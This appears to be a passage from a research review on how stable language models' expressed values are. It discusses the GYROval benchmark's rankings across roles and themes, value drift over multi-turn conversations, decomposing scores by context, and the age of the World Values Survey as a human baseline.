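Didenko and colleagues designed the GYROval benchmark to test whether models keep the same ranking relative to one another across situations, which none of these experiments shows. It contains 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and covers seven themes and four roles for the model. Half of the scenarios contrast obedience with personal freedom (the emancipative side), and half contrast sacred with secular values. A model's score is the share of its choices on the emancipative or secular side. Twenty models answered every scenario at least 30 times at a temperature of zero.

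Repeatability was almost perfect, with a median of about 99.5% identical answers. This is partly due to the temperature and the type of question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 0.2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers over five runs on more than half of the items in an emoji-prediction task.

The levels were far less stable:

| Role of the model | Average share of emancipative or secular choices |
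| --- | --- |
| Acting as an agent | 0.573 |
| Choosing on someone's behalf | 0.619 |
| Advising someone | 0.669 |
| Judging someone else's behavior | 0.797 |

The highest- and lowest-scoring roles differed by 0.224, more than a fifth of the scale. Themes differed almost as much, from 0.549 for science to 0.756 for family. Mistral Medium 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted by no more than 0.12 between roles on either axis, whereas the Russian model A-vibe shifted by 0.50 on the sacred–secular axis. A model can therefore repeat its answers almost perfectly and still answer very differently in different roles. But part of the gap between roles may be due to the content of the scenarios, since each role has its own, unlike in the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues.

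To compare rankings, Didenko and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 when every situation puts the models in the same order and averages 1/m for random orders in m situations. It is related to the average rank correlation between two situations by

ρ̄ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

Across the four roles, W was 0.74 on the emancipative axis and 0.51 on the sacred–secular axis, which correspond to average correlations between roles of 0.65 and 0.35. Even if the models' values were perfectly stable, the correlations would not reach 1, because different roles and themes use different scenarios. The researchers therefore estimated the highest attainable correlations, which are given here in brackets.

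| What changed | Emancipative axis | Sacred–secular axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |
| Theme | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| English or Russian, 11 models | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Temperature, 11 models | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |

The models' order was more stable than chance would produce in every case, but it was steadier at the ends of the ranking than in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role on both axes. T-Lite, another Russian model, went from 19th to 4th place on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b went from 4th to 18th on the sacred–secular axis. Moves of 9 to 14 places were typical of models in the middle, which often have similar scores, so a small change in score can move a model past several others.

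How stable a ranking of models is depends on which models are in it and how far apart they score. In a side experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write texts in five contexts and ranked the models on emotions and personality traits. The average W was 0.66, close to Didenko and colleagues' results, but Trhlik's team took it as evidence that the rankings were unstable. Their models differed by only about 0.3 percentage points, whereas the GYROval scores ran from 0.551 to 0.839.

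The order of the options in GYROval could make the ranking look more stable than it is. The emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically, and they did not vary the order in the main experiment. A model that favours second options would score high in every role and theme, so its stable place in the ranking would partly reflect that preference. An earlier pilot found no substantial order effect, but the researchers no longer have its details. They plan to repeat the test with both orders, which should show whether order affects the results.

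### Change over a conversation

Most of these tests end after one answer, while people may talk to a chatbot for an hour. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, staged ten-turn conversations between another model in the role of a user and one of three assistants, Qwen3 14B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. They estimated values from the assistant's internal activations, using a probe that they had trained on labelled texts. If z_a and z_b are the standardised probe scores for two opposed values at turn t, the balance between them and its change over the conversation are

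A_t = z_a − z_b  and  drift = A_10 − A_1

The balance between values shifted even without instructions to favour one. Qwen3 14B moved by 0.97 towards universalism and away from power, and by 0.87 towards security and away from self-direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the balance between universalism and power did not change on average. When a user pushed for power, the assistants went from favouring universalism to favouring power overall. When a user pushed for security, the assistants moved towards it but still favoured self-direction, which they had favoured more strongly from the start.

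The researchers also steered the assistant towards one value while the user pushed for the opposite one. The assistant usually ended up on the side that matched its original leaning, and steering that worked in the first few turns often faded or reversed. Kim and colleagues also saw the effect of a value they set in the opening prompt gradually shrink towards neutral over 100 turns. A test that ends after one reply can therefore make steering look more durable than it is.

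The probe is a weak point because its input is the whole conversation, including the user's messages. If the user keeps bringing up burglaries, the security score may rise even if the assistant's advice stays the same. Rating the advice separately would show whether the advice changed too.

Simulated people can also look stable when their values are distorted from the start. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models took on the value profiles of World Values Survey respondents and talked to one another. Only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o drifted by the stricter of two criteria, and 6.4% of those played by Gemma 4 E4B. Yet the values of the simulated population were distorted, and many characters with moderate profiles ended up closer to traditional and survival values. The measure of drift compares a character's first two conversations with its complete history, so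 it misses any distortion already present in those conversations. It also understates later change, because the complete history includes the first two conversations.

People's reported priorities aren't entirely steady either. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults give advice on real dilemmas, some after up to ten minutes of conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. People who had chatted put more weight on personal goals than those who had read a fixed text written by AI, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a PVQ scale. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. Brief shifts are therefore compatible with a lasting value hierarchy, at least in people. A similar recovery in a chatbot would be weaker evidence of settled values, because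 a new conversation starts from the same trained model and carries nothing over from the last one unless the product stores memories.

### Reporting a score for each context

Trhlik and colleagues propose that any claim about a model's preferences should name the contexts in which researchers measured them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues go further and treat the values a model expresses as the joint result of its training, the prompt and its reasoning, which is one reason they describe values as a distribution. In both cases a model would no longer have one benevolence score, but a score for each context. Such scores can be split into four parts:

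s(m, c) = μ + a_m + b_c + d_mc

Here μ is the overall average, a_m is model m's consistent difference from that average across contexts, b_c is the effect of context c on all models, and d_mc is model m's particular response to context c. A large b_c shifts every model's level without changing their ranking, so only d_mc can change the order. In the invented table, A and B both lose 1.4 points of benevolence between family and work advice while C gains 0.1, and C comes out on top because of this difference in response. Didenko and colleagues have not yet calculated this split for their data. It would show how much of the movement in the middle of their ranking comes from real differences in how models respond and how much comes from noise.

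The main drawback of scoring each context separately is that results are harder to compare. Ten values in five contexts make 50 scores per model, and two studies that use different contexts may have no score in common. Averaging over contexts gives a single number, but that number depends on the share of scenarios from each context. With the GYROval averages, a test in which three quarters of the scenarios ask for judgments and one quarter for action as an agent would give 0.741. Reversing the proportions would give 0.629 for the same models. A developer could also choose the contexts in which its model looks best.

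Attributing every inconsistency to context would also make the claim that a model has values impossible to test, as would blaming the test for every odd score. Context is a testable explanation only if researchers say in advance which contexts should matter. For example, a theory could predict that a model's priorities will differ between advising and acting but will not change after a conversation about chess.

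Still, the usual alternative of asking a bare question is no better, because that is also a context, and few people use a chatbot that way. A reasonable compromise would be for every study to include the same small set of common tasks and report the score for each task and the range across them. Researchers could then add contexts that matter for their own question. An average across tasks would be useful for comparing models that are far apart, but not for choosing between two in the middle of a ranking.

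### The human standard ages

The human answers also depend on when they were given. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022 and was still the most recent when Zhang, Chen and colleagues used it in September 2026. The age of the data affects the comparison between a new model and people, as noted earlier. Differences in survey dates also affect the distances between countries, since some took part before the pandemic and others after it had begun.

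How much this matters depends on the questions. As Rahman and colleagues note, a person's broad value priorities usually change over years, so answers to the PVQ should stay accurate for longer than opinions on immigration or a current government. But a national average can shift even when people's positions relative to one another don't. If everyone in a country became slightly more concerned about security, the average for that value would rise while people's ranking on it stayed the same.

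An old survey is still a good baseline for comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one. The human answers stay the same, so any change in the distance between them and the models' answers must come from the models or from how researchers tested them. An old survey is much weaker evidence that a model agrees with people today. Studies that claim such agreement should give the year each country was surveyed and check the result against a newer survey where one exists.
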